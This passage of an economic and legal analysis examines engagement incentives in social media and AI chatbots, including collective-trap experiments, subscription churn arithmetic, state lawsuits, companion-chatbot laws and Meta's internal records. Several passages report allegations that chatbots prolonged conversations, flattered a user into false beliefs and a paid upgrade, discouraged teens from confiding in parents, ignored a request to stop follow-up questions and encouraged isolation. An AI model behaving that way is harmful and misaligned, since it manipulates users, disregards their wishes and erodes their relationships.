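Meta's lawyers used the argument in the Los Angeles trial. The plaintiff, called KGM in court papers, claims that early use of social media addicted her and worsened her depression. According to Huamani and Ortutay, the defence pointed to medical records that showed a turbulent home life, and lawyers for both Meta and YouTube argued that she used the platforms to cope. Zuckerberg has made the point more generally about AI companions. In a passage from the Patel interview reproduced by FlowingData (2025), he says that the average American has fewer than three friends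 and wants something like 15, and that AI will "probably not" replace in-person relationships.

National time-use surveys give the argument some support. The University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* describes a 2022 review by Jeffrey Hall and Dong Liu, who plotted face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia from 1995 to 2021. It fell steadily in all three countries, starting well before social media. Hall thinks that time on social media came mostly from television, work and housework, and that longer working hours and commuting are what compete with seeing people. When people stopped commuting during the pandemic, they spent the time working.

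These trends make it unlikely that social media started the decline. They can't show whether the decline would have slowed without it, and social media could have continued a decline that an earlier product started. The reason a person started using an app also doesn't show what happened to her alternatives afterwards.

The compensation argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim about competition. If an app keeps a user because she has nobody else to talk to, it has not beaten any rival for her time, and her loyalty is weak evidence of its quality. She may still be much better off with the app than without it.

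### Earlier fears about new media

People have long worried about new media. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) quotes Socrates' warning that writing would "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls" and mentions a 1565 complaint that the printing press was bombarding people with information. The paper argues that people make these complaints about whatever is new, and that personal experience with a technology makes them less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. The psychologist Amy Orben calls this pattern a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". In a passage quoted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, she asks psychologists to consider whether their own part in the cycle does society any good. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) argues that portable cameras and drones went through "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them, and that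 some current worries about AI may fade in the same way.

This record is a good reason to distrust alarm based only on novelty, but it is weaker evidence that nothing was lost. Socrates may well have been right that people who can write things down memorise less. Later generations didn't mind, perhaps because writing was worth far more than the skill it displaced, or because nobody alive remembered having the skill. The finding that people fear a technology less when they grew up with it fits either explanation, since someone who has always had a product can't compare it with life before it.

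The list of panics is also selective, because it leaves out warnings that proved correct, such as the early ones about cigarettes. Printers in 1565 could not test thousands of versions of a page on millions of readers and keep whichever held their attention longest.

### Collective traps

The main reply to the value view is that people's choices may be poor evidence of whether a product makes them better off, because each person chooses when everybody else already uses it. This can be true even if people choose sensibly and would pay to keep the product.

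Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), which the *American Economic Review* published in December 2025. They first asked each student to choose repeatedly between keeping a TikTok or Instagram account and deactivating it for four weeks for a sum of money. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a student could be selected to deactivate her account for that amount only if it exceeded the minimum she had indicated. Exaggerating her minimum could therefore lose her a deal she wanted and could never raise the payment.

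Next, the researchers asked for the minimum payment she would accept to quit if they had already asked all the other participating students at her university to quit for pay. Finally, they told her that one student, chosen at random, would decide whether to deactivate every participant's account, including their own. The others would receive just enough money to make up for their loss, so she did not need to worry about them. She could ask for payment to choose deactivation, or give up money to get it.

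| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| She quits alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| She quits after the others have had offers to quit | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits, including her | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first row is the usual measure of consumer surplus, and it is fairly close to Goodman and colleagues' Instagram estimate of $59 over four weeks. The third row has the opposite sign because it compares the present with a campus where everyone has quit and there is hardly any TikTok, whereas the first row compares it with being the only student who isn't on TikTok.

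In the notation of Bursztyn and colleagues,

individual surplus = product market surplus − *u*(0, *X*)

where *u*(0, *X*) is how a non-user feels when a fraction *X* of other people use the product. Economists usually set that term to zero. With the TikTok averages, 55 = −24 − *u*(0, *X*), so *u*(0, *X*) is −79. Being left out costs the average user $79 over four weeks, and she avoids that by staying on a service whose existence costs her $24. Adding up individual valuations would count her as a $55 gain. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that their own figures hold other people's behaviour fixed.

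This is a *collective trap*, and it can catch people who have self-control and foresight. Among students who kept using a platform they wished did not exist, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as a reason. Addiction was a common answer only for TikTok, at 33%, compared with 11% for Instagram.

The second row of the table suggests that users would find it hard to escape the trap by agreeing to quit together. Even when others had offers to quit, roughly 70% of users still wanted money to quit themselves. Many would like everyone to leave but also to be among the few who stay, so a voluntary pact would tend to break down.

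### How firm the result is

When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same procedure on map apps, users wanted payment even when everyone would lose access, so the method doesn't automatically produce negative values. This helps address the worry that the students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits.

The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and most respondents were women. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who were willing. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, although the average was negative. Among TikTok users, 60% were willing to pay for a shared four-week break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without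 the app. Some users may want a shared break without wanting to lose the app permanently.

The mass deactivation never happened on any campus. The researchers had promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never reached that threshold. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely gave valuations at least as negative as the rest. But they were still predicting what a campus without the platform would be like, and nobody could test those predictions.

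A follow-up, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), raises a different problem, which is that the value people place on other apps can depend on whether they alone lose TikTok or everyone does. It surveyed 900 young TikTok users in January 2025, days before a possible American ban, and asked how much they would need to be paid to give up another app if TikTok stayed, if they alone lost it, and if everyone did. When respondents alone lost TikTok, the share who valued Instagram more exceeded the share who valued it less by 14 percentage points. The difference was 48 points when everyone lost it. For Snapchat, a messaging app, it rose from about zero to 15 points.

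The same paper describes more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates who jointly limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut from those apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. The challenge had no control group, and two of the researchers hold equity in NOMO, a company that supplied data for the study.

This matters because students might want to shut TikTok down in the hope that everyone would move to a better app. The earlier study discounted that explanation partly because of evidence that people who give up social media mostly turn to other things, but those people had quit by themselves. The follow-up suggests that this evidence may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole campus quits. Some of the $24 may therefore reflect a preference for a different platform, and a campus that got rid of TikTok might regain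 much less of its old social life than the students hoped.

Collective traps also give firms a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can raise demand this way without improving its product, and they want regulators to target features that mainly penalise non-users. One example in the original study is the green bubble that marks messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one. Neither publication measures how often firms choose features for this reason.

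Traps can also arise without an engagement target. Luxury handbag makers don't optimise for daily active users, yet in a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it. In the same survey, 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. The studies undermine the inference from use to value, but they don't show that engagement optimisation caused the trap.

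### What the value view has to show

Heavy use is good evidence of value only if people foresaw, when they took up a product, what would happen to their alternatives. The forward-looking addict in Becker and Murphy's model foresees this and accepts it, but the naive customer in Triviza's model does not foresee it. Surplus estimates can't be used to distinguish these cases because they come from people who already use the product. A better test would be to ask new users to predict how often they will see friends in a year's time, or whether they will be able to find their way around without a map, and then compare those predictions with what happens to them and to similar people who never signed up.

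People's use must also be close to what they would choose in advance. The self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues measured are a substantial exception, although they account for less than a third of social media use.

Lastly, the product has to look worthwhile compared with a world in which nobody had taken it up. On average, TikTok fails that test among the students in the experiment, while map apps pass it easily. But students might value map apps highly partly because they never learned to get around without them, so people can depend on a product for lack of alternatives even when they aren't using it just because others do.

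## The case that the incentive depends on revenue, metrics and liability

Firms differ in what they earn from an extra minute of use, how long they wait before judging a design, and what they pay when someone is harmed. On the third view, these factors determine whether a firm gains when its users' alternatives decline. The case for displacement and the case for value, by contrast, both treat engagement as something every firm wants.

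### What a minute and a month are worth

Suppose someone uses an AI chatbot for 900 minutes a month, or half an hour a day, and each minute costs the company 0.2 cents in computing. This table compares four ways of earning money from her, with hypothetical figures:

| How the firm earns | Profit from one more minute | Profit from one more month |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, 1 cent a minute | 0.8 cents | $7.20 |
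| Flat subscription, $20 a month | −0.2 cents | $18.20 |
| Usage-based pricing, 2 cents a minute | 1.8 cents | $16.20 |
| In-app purchases, $5 per 1,000 minutes on average | 0.3 cents | $2.70 |

All four revenue models reward keeping a customer for another month, but under a flat subscription each extra minute of use adds costs without adding revenue. A company funded by advertising therefore has a reason to prolong conversations, while one that charges a flat fee would rather keep them short, provided the customer still renews.

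Usage-based pricing rewards minutes most in this example, but the user sees the bill and can respond to it. In the experiment by Goodman and colleagues, people cut their Facebook use by about three-quarters when each hour cost them $4 in lost payments. In-app purchases spread the bill over many small sums, which makes it easier to overlook. Ichihashi and Kim give the example of loot boxes, bundles of randomly chosen items in video games, and cite research that found their use correlated with problem gambling among adult players. If a few people make most of the purchases, the firm may earn the most from those who find it hardest to stop.

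### What lower churn is worth to a subscription business

If a subscription service loses 5% of its customers every month, 95% of new subscribers make a second payment, about 90% make a third, and so on. The average subscriber makes 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, payments, which at $20 a month comes to $400. If the firm cuts the monthly loss to 4%, the average rises to 25 payments, or $500. Extra messages from a subscriber add computing costs but no revenue.

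A subscription thus removes the firm's direct reward for increasing the time users spend on the product, but keeps the reward for making the product hard to leave. The firm gets the extra $100 whether subscribers stay because the answers improved, because cancelling is a nuisance, because the chatbot stores two years of their conversations, or because they have lost touch with the people they used to ask.

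A subscription business earns nothing directly from extra minutes of use, but it still has a reason to encourage a habit if heavier use makes subscribers less likely to cancel. At 5% churn, the subscriber in the table brings in $364 of profit over 20 months. If heavier use cut churn to 4%, the firm could let her triple her use to an hour and a half a day and still make slightly more profit from her.

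The reward for cutting churn by one percentage point also grows as churn falls. Going from 20% to 19% adds about $5 per subscriber, and going from 2% to 1% adds $1,000. Halving churn is presumably much harder than cutting it by a twentieth, though.

### What changes when platforms charge a price

Ichihashi and Kim compare free platforms, which earn from attention, with platforms that charge a price unrelated to use, as Netflix does. In their model, addictive features earn the paid platforms nothing and make people less willing to join, so every paid platform sets addictiveness to zero. Each charges the amount it adds to the consumer's total payoff, given that she can also use the others, so a monopolist's price equals her entire gain from joining.

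Even with competition, she isn't always better off paying. Ichihashi and Kim prove that if she has a fixed amount of attention and no other use for it, and at least two platforms compete, she does better with the free, more addictive services. Solving the example from the earlier table for two platforms, with an attention cap of 1 and no cost of attention, gives these results:

| | Free, earning from attention | Flat price |
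|---|---|---|
| Addictiveness | 0.168 | 0 |
| Value of the two services to the consumer | 0.565 | 0.787 |
| Total she pays | 0 | 0.310 |
| What she keeps | 0.565 | 0.477 |

Charging a price improves the services by 0.222, but the user pays 0.310 for the improvement. This result assumes that she has no better use for her time, which is unrealistic for someone who could spend it with friends. Still, it shows that replacing advertising with subscriptions can improve products and leave users worse off.

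The model also treats the consumer's other options as fixed, although the price a firm can charge depends on them. The woman in the earlier illustration would have paid at most 1 a month for a subscription when she switched to the app, but up to 5.7 six months later, when her friendships had faded. A flat price removes the reward for adding features people would rather not have, but it gives the firm a simple way to profit when their alternatives get worse.

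### Advertising against subscription for AI answers

Many AI companies earn money from both advertising and subscriptions. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* works out when a company should put an advertisement in an answer to someone who doesn't subscribe. An advertisement earns money immediately, but an answer without one adds to the good experience that leads people to keep using the service and eventually subscribe. The company should show the advertisement only if it is worth more than those later gains.

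For example, suppose showing an advertisement would earn 4 cents, and leaving it out raises the chance that the person subscribes by one in 10,000. If a subscriber is worth $364 in profit, leaving it out is worth 3.6 cents, so the company shows it. If churn falls to 4%, a subscriber is worth $455 and leaving it out is worth about 4.6 cents, so the company drops it. Subscribers who are unlikely to cancel can therefore pay for a better free version, much as captive customers pay for the opening bargains in Farrell and Klemperer's model.

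In the paper's simulations, policies with many advertisements earned more at first but shrank the user base, and switching to ad-free answers later did not recover the loss. Competition pushes companies further towards ad-free answers, because annoyed users can go to a rival. However, the main version of the model assumes that subscribers never leave, so it can't show what a company would do to keep them, including any effect of the incentive to make its product hard to leave.

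### How AI companies earn from consumers

OpenAI sells ChatGPT in several subscription tiers and offers a limited version free. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) puts ChatGPT's revenue at $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 and $2 billion a month by spring 2026, a sixfold rise. In early 2026 OpenAI also began testing advertisements for American adults on the free version and the cheapest subscription. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* reports that Google has also added advertising to its AI products, while Anthropic has kept it out of its chatbot Claude. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see.

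When OpenAI announced its advertising plans, it promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That fits its earlier account of what it measures, although it still tracks whether people return. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that advertising would give it a reason to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they come back. It is right that subscriptions differ on the length of use, since they don't reward long sessions. But a subscription also gives a company a reason to encourage frequent use, because people who come back are the ones who renew.

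A subscription with several tiers isn't completely flat either. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed on June 1, says that a user's available computing power depends on their tier. Someone who talks to ChatGPT more may reach a limit and upgrade, so extra minutes can bring in revenue. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed replies to prolong conversations so that users would upgrade, and also because longer conversations supply training data and raise the company's market value. It gives the example of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one at once. One case can't show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way. But training data and market value could give a company reason to want extra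 minutes under any of the four revenue models.

### Short-run and long-run metrics

A firm's choice of metric can matter as much as how it earns money, because teams keep whichever design scores best in their tests. Suppose an app earns from advertising at the rate in the first table and tests two changes. One adds more notifications. The other encourages users to bring their worries to the app first, and over several months many lose the habit of calling friends.

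| Design | Minutes per month | Monthly churn | Profit in first month | Profit over average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 900 | 5% | $7.20 | $144 |
| More notifications | 990 | 6% | $7.92 | $132 |
| Worries come to the app first | 900 | 4% | $7.20 | $180 |

The notifications look better in a one-month test of minutes, but they reduce profit over a user's whole stay because they drive people away faster than they add use. This is the main argument for long-run metrics. As in the model by Calvano and colleagues, the choice depends on the firm's discount factor, the weight it puts on future revenue. In this example, a firm that values a dollar next month at less than about 95 cents today would still choose the notifications. A start-up that has to show growth before its next round of funding might be that impatient.

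The last row shows where the longer metric fails. The design that displaces friends scores best of the three on that metric, and a short test would have found no difference between that design and the current version. A real improvement that cut churn to 4% would produce the same figures.

A firm would need to measure something outside its product to tell the two apart. It could ask users how often they see friends and compare their answers with those of a group that never received the feature. It could also pay some users to stop for a month and record whether they found another way to meet the same needs. Neither measurement brings in revenue, and both could produce embarrassing evidence in a lawsuit.

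### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

Liability can change the incentive by adding a legal cost to a design that would otherwise be profitable. How well this works depends on which designs and harms the law covers.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls this the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot and says Kentucky claims that the design elicits emotional attachment. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the product of encouraging isolation, suicide and self-injury, and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. In the $400 example, five subscribers would bring in that much over their whole stay. If courts counted a violation for every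 harmed user, the penalty could easily exceed the revenue from keeping those users. As of December 7, the court papers that Bot Mutiny had reviewed contained no ruling on the allegations.

The company may not be able to pay. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised reorganisation or sale, on October 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the court to ensure that any sale protects children and users' data. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company's limits on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them. In late November, Bell's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (2026) reported that states were trying to stop the sale of users' chat histories. Those histories help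 tie users to one companion, so a buyer would also acquire part of what makes it hard for them to switch.

Florida's case against OpenAI comes closest to alleging displacement. The state alleges that ChatGPT imitates empathy "to supplant human relationships" and that this leads people to buy more expensive subscriptions. Its claims include deceptive practices and product liability. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists behavioural addiction among the risks that OpenAI allegedly failed to warn about. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). An age limit would remove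 the reward for keeping children as users but leave the incentive unchanged for adults.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that these are mainly consumer-protection cases, which depend on whether the company sold a dangerous product and lied about it. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later added $567 million. The day after the New Mexico jury's verdict, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. At the revenue Route Fifty reports, ChatGPT would earn the New Mexico total of $942 million in about two weeks, though several such verdicts would add up.

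A claim of deception mostly affects what a company tells people about its product. OpenAI could meet part of it by advertising ChatGPT more cautiously, without changing what its tests reward. Some of the states are also asking courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, and Arizona objects to the design as well as the marketing. Arizona alleges that OpenAI built the chatbot to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged engagement, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Arizona also claims ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. If that is true, the chatbot has been directly steering them away from alternatives.

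OpenAI replied that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that it reminds people to take breaks. These figures are more relevant to the claim about prolonged engagement than to dependence, because a teenager could take every serious worry to a chatbot in well under 15 minutes a day, and an average can hide a small number of very heavy users.

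Private lawsuits can target a single feature. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a woman who repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with follow-up questions and who alleges that it kept resuming them. A verdict for her would attach a financial cost to a design that lengthens conversations. But a court would first have to accept that product liability law applies. In cases over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

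State investigations may affect companies' use of metrics before any court ruling does. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's records on user engagement and retention, in an inquiry that involves 42 states. A company that expects to hand over records of its launch decisions has a reason to document better grounds for them than retention. A document on the Iowa Attorney General's website classes the manipulation of users to increase retention as a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's autonomy. That classification covers the monthly reward, which most of the lawsuits do not address.

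Nearly all these cases depend on severe and visible harm, such as suicide, violence or delusion. Someone who gradually stops calling her friends has no obvious date of injury and may not feel injured. OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that defence would be very hard to rebut in a case about slow displacement. Liability is therefore likely to make companies more careful with users in crisis but do little about the ordinary decline of friendships and skills.

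### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that the companion isn't a person, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to keep sexual content away from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

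The three-hour reminders are the only provisions in either law that target time spent, and they affect only extreme sessions. A teenager with the average use OpenAI reports would take at least 12 days to accumulate three hours. Neither law limits what a company may do to keep a subscriber from month to month, such as having a companion chatbot plead with users who try to say goodbye. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

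New York's legal definition of an AI companion includes systems with features that foster attachment: they remember earlier conversations to keep people engaged and ask unprompted questions about their emotions. These features help determine which products the law covers, but companies are still free to build them.

### A fiduciary duty

A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has to put someone else's interests first when making decisions on that person's behalf. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of AI assistants owe this kind of duty to users who come to rely on the assistants over weeks or months. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and personality, and users can't check whether how it uses that control serves them. Lange argues that a developer who designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned has in effect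 undertaken to act in the user's interest.

The proposal targets how companies choose designs. Lange sorts their measurements into three groups. Signals that track real benefit to users create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect guide, and they become a problem of loyalty if a company knows they are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue put the company in direct conflict with its users. OpenAI's use of return visits is hard to classify because the company treats them as evidence of usefulness and also earns money from them.

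Unlike a lawsuit for injury, the duty of loyalty doesn't require proof of harm, which is a large advantage. A trustee who puts a client's money into her own business has broken her duty even if the investment does well. By the same reasoning, a company breaks its duty if it lets its interest in retention shape how a chatbot responds, and nobody would have to show how many friends a user would have had without the product.

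A company with such a conflict should eliminate it if possible. If not, it should stop the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if that also fails, it should end the activity. Lange suggests separating engagement teams from those that train and evaluate the assistant, and keeping records that outsiders can review. These measures wouldn't remove the extra $100 that a subscriber brings in when churn falls, so the company's owners would still want to retain subscribers. Lange concedes that the separation is harder for AI assistants than in finance, because the engagement metric is often also the target of optimisation, while a financial commission is at least distinct from the advice.

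Some of his other measures address dependence more directly. He wants companies to preserve users' history and make it portable where possible, which would make it easier to switch to a rival. He also wants them to monitor for harms that build up slowly, including a socially isolated user's growing dependence on an assistant at the expense of human relationships.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, arguing that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that courts couldn't enforce the duty at scale, and that the label might prevent stronger measures. Lange tries to avoid these objections by limiting the duty to extended use of AI assistants and presenting it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. The duty would not necessarily cover models that people run on their own computers.

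Lange also notes that the standard method of training on human ratings can produce sycophancy whatever the company's revenue model, so removing the commercial conflict would not by itself remove the behaviour. A company that watches for slow harms also has to observe its users more closely, which gives it more power over them.

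## Whether engagement targets change what social media firms build

Engagement targets can be blamed for whatever social media products displace only if the targets change the products and those changes alter how people spend their time. Lawsuits have revealed emails and presentations that bear on the first condition. The best evidence on the second comes from experiments that change how a feed selects posts and leave the rest of the app unchanged.

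### K.G.M. v. Meta

The 20-year-old plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to The Washington Times (2026). American law shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design. They argued that features such as autoplay lead people to use the platforms longer and less intentionally.

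The Express Tribune (2026) reports that jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of raising the time users spent by double-digit percentage points. He had told Congress in 2021 that he did not give Instagram's teams the goal of maximising time on the app. In court he stood by that statement and called the 2022 "milestones" a "gut check" for senior management.

Even if Meta dropped its goals for time, as he testified, time could still have shaped Instagram through decisions about what to launch. The milestones rose from 40 minutes a day to 46, or 15%, in three years. The new feed component that Kuaishou tested raised time by 0.351%, so Instagram would need about 40 changes of that size to match that rise. If two-thirds of ideas fail, it would have to test about 120. Some of the growth could come from other causes, such as better videos from users, but managers who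 check their progress against such a figure will notice when launches stop adding minutes.

Other exhibits concerned children. Meta estimated in 2015 that 30% of Americans aged 10 to 12 used Instagram, although the minimum age is 13. One document contained a goal to increase the time 10-year-olds spent there. WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* reports these details and adds that Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old. By 2020 Meta knew that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. A firm that wants retention has a reason to care about that finding, even if its rules exclude children that young.

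The defence pointed to the plaintiff's troubled home life and argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media platform. After the verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Newsday.

On March 25 the jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages, recommended another $3 million as punishment, and held Meta 70% responsible. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The jury did not have to decide whether engagement targets produced the careless design that hurt her, or whether she would have had more friends without it.

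Two teenagers brought the next Los Angeles case, but no jury heard it. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before opening statements, Meta settled days before, and Snap settled on November 2, all on confidential terms. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that one longtime critic of Snap thinks the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. Settlements keep such documents out of open court, whatever the companies' reasons for settling.

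### School, sleep and friends in the firms' records

A larger collection of quotations appears in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), from a separate federal case in which school districts are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The districts' lawyers chose the passages to help their clients, and many are only a phrase long, so they are better evidence of what people at Meta discussed than of how typical those discussions were.

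The evidence on time spent is fairly direct. Instagram's chief executive, Adam Mosseri, testified about Zuckerberg's suggestion to make teenagers' time spent the top goal for 2017. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement. One Meta document put the lifetime value of a user who joined Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than that of a user who joined at any other teenage age, because those who joined at 13 stayed so long. It recommended that Meta "acquire teens as young as possible".

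Simons also recalled a case in which the incentive seems to have determined what users saw. Facebook's advertising system was showing new mothers advertisements that could make them feel bad about their bodies. A colleague had worked on ways to change this but couldn't get them launched because people would have clicked on fewer advertisements. This is one man's memory of a colleague's work, and it concerns advertising revenue more than time spent. It is still unusually useful evidence because Facebook had another version available and turned it down for a commercial reason.

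Competition had a similar effect. After TikTok's American launch in 2018 slowed Instagram's growth among teenagers, Meta rushed to release Reels, its own short-video feed. One witness described "clear market competitive motivations to build that product fast". Meta made more than 100 launches in the first half of 2021 and recorded that 17 of them had weakened protections for users. Ichihashi and Kim's model predicts this kind of response when attention is scarce, because each platform has to take users' time from the other.

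Meta wanted some of the time that teenagers spent at school. One employee wrote that the company should optimise for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk in the middle of Chemistry". A smiley followed, so the remark was at least half joking. But Meta did send notifications called "school blasts" to students at particular schools, in order to "tip schools from inactive to active". Its staff had found that a teenager's engagement rose with the share of schoolmates who used the app. This dependence on schoolmates also makes a collective trap possible. Lieff Cabraser adds that Meta could tell when teenagers were at school but did not use this to reduce their engagement during lessons.

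The evidence on sleep and friends comes mainly from Meta's research on what it called "problematic use". A user met the definition if they lacked control over their Facebook use or felt guilty about it, and if it also harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Both conditions had to be true "very often" or "all the time". In a 2018 survey of 20,000 American users, Meta classed 3.1% as severe cases. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5%, but Meta had changed the questions and the countries, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In a separate survey of 1,000 teenagers, 19% said that Instagram made them "miss out on life" often or very often.

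These figures are based on users' own views of what caused their problems, but they show that a firm can measure effects outside its product. The measure could have changed Instagram or Facebook only if teams had to consult it before launching a feature.

McGraw Hill's *Lawsuit Alleges Social Media Giants Buried Their Own Research* (2026) quotes remarks about other companies from the same litigation. YouTube staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well-aligned" with their efforts on digital wellbeing. Snapchat executives once acknowledged that users with "the Snapchat addiction have no room for anything else".

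These records show an aim to gain users' time, including during lessons, and an awareness that some users' sleep and relationships were suffering. None of them shows an aim to weaken users' alternatives. A pupil who looked at Instagram in chemistry missed part of the lesson. Meta gained from the time the pupil spent on the app, but would have gained nothing more if the pupil had failed the subject. The Snapchat remark comes closest to describing people whose alternatives had lapsed, but it reads as an observation about users rather than a plan. This lack of evident intent fits the displacement case, which doesn't require anyone to intend the damage. It would also fit if the damage was small, so intent can't settle the matter.

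### When firms have accepted less use

Firms sometimes give up engagement voluntarily. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook had made changes, including showing fewer viral videos, that cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes per daily user. He said the new approach would be good for the business over the long term. A 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, *Notifications: why less is more*, describes a test in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. They visited less at first, but in the long run their visits recovered and they were more satisfied.

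Both decisions look like those of the patient firm in Calvano and colleagues' model, which gives up minutes of use now to keep users later. They count against the idea that Meta always chooses more time spent now, but they don't show that it limits its pursuit of retention, the target that rewards the decline of users' alternatives.

Meta accepted a much larger cut under legal pressure. In August 2026, days into a federal trial, it settled with more than 50 attorneys general for up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. The main limits on use appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

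| Default for users under 18 | Now agreed | If rival platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |

Meta will also silence notifications to teenagers overnight and during school hours. Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block.

The two-hour limit, which covers Instagram and Facebook together, matters for the heaviest users, not for a teenager who spends 46 minutes a day there. According to a document that Lieff Cabraser quotes, more than 550,000 American teenagers spent 28 hours a week on Instagram, or four hours a day. The limit would at least halve their use, unless their parents lifted it.

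The settlement does less about the designs that made it easy to spend four hours on Meta's platforms. A Stanford researcher points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that it doesn't address infinite scroll. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalised ranking, and the Massachusetts Attorney General mentions prompts offering to turn off autoplay, but both depend on the teenager's choice. The states had accused Instagram of promoting "Take a Break", an earlier voluntary tool that few teenagers used.

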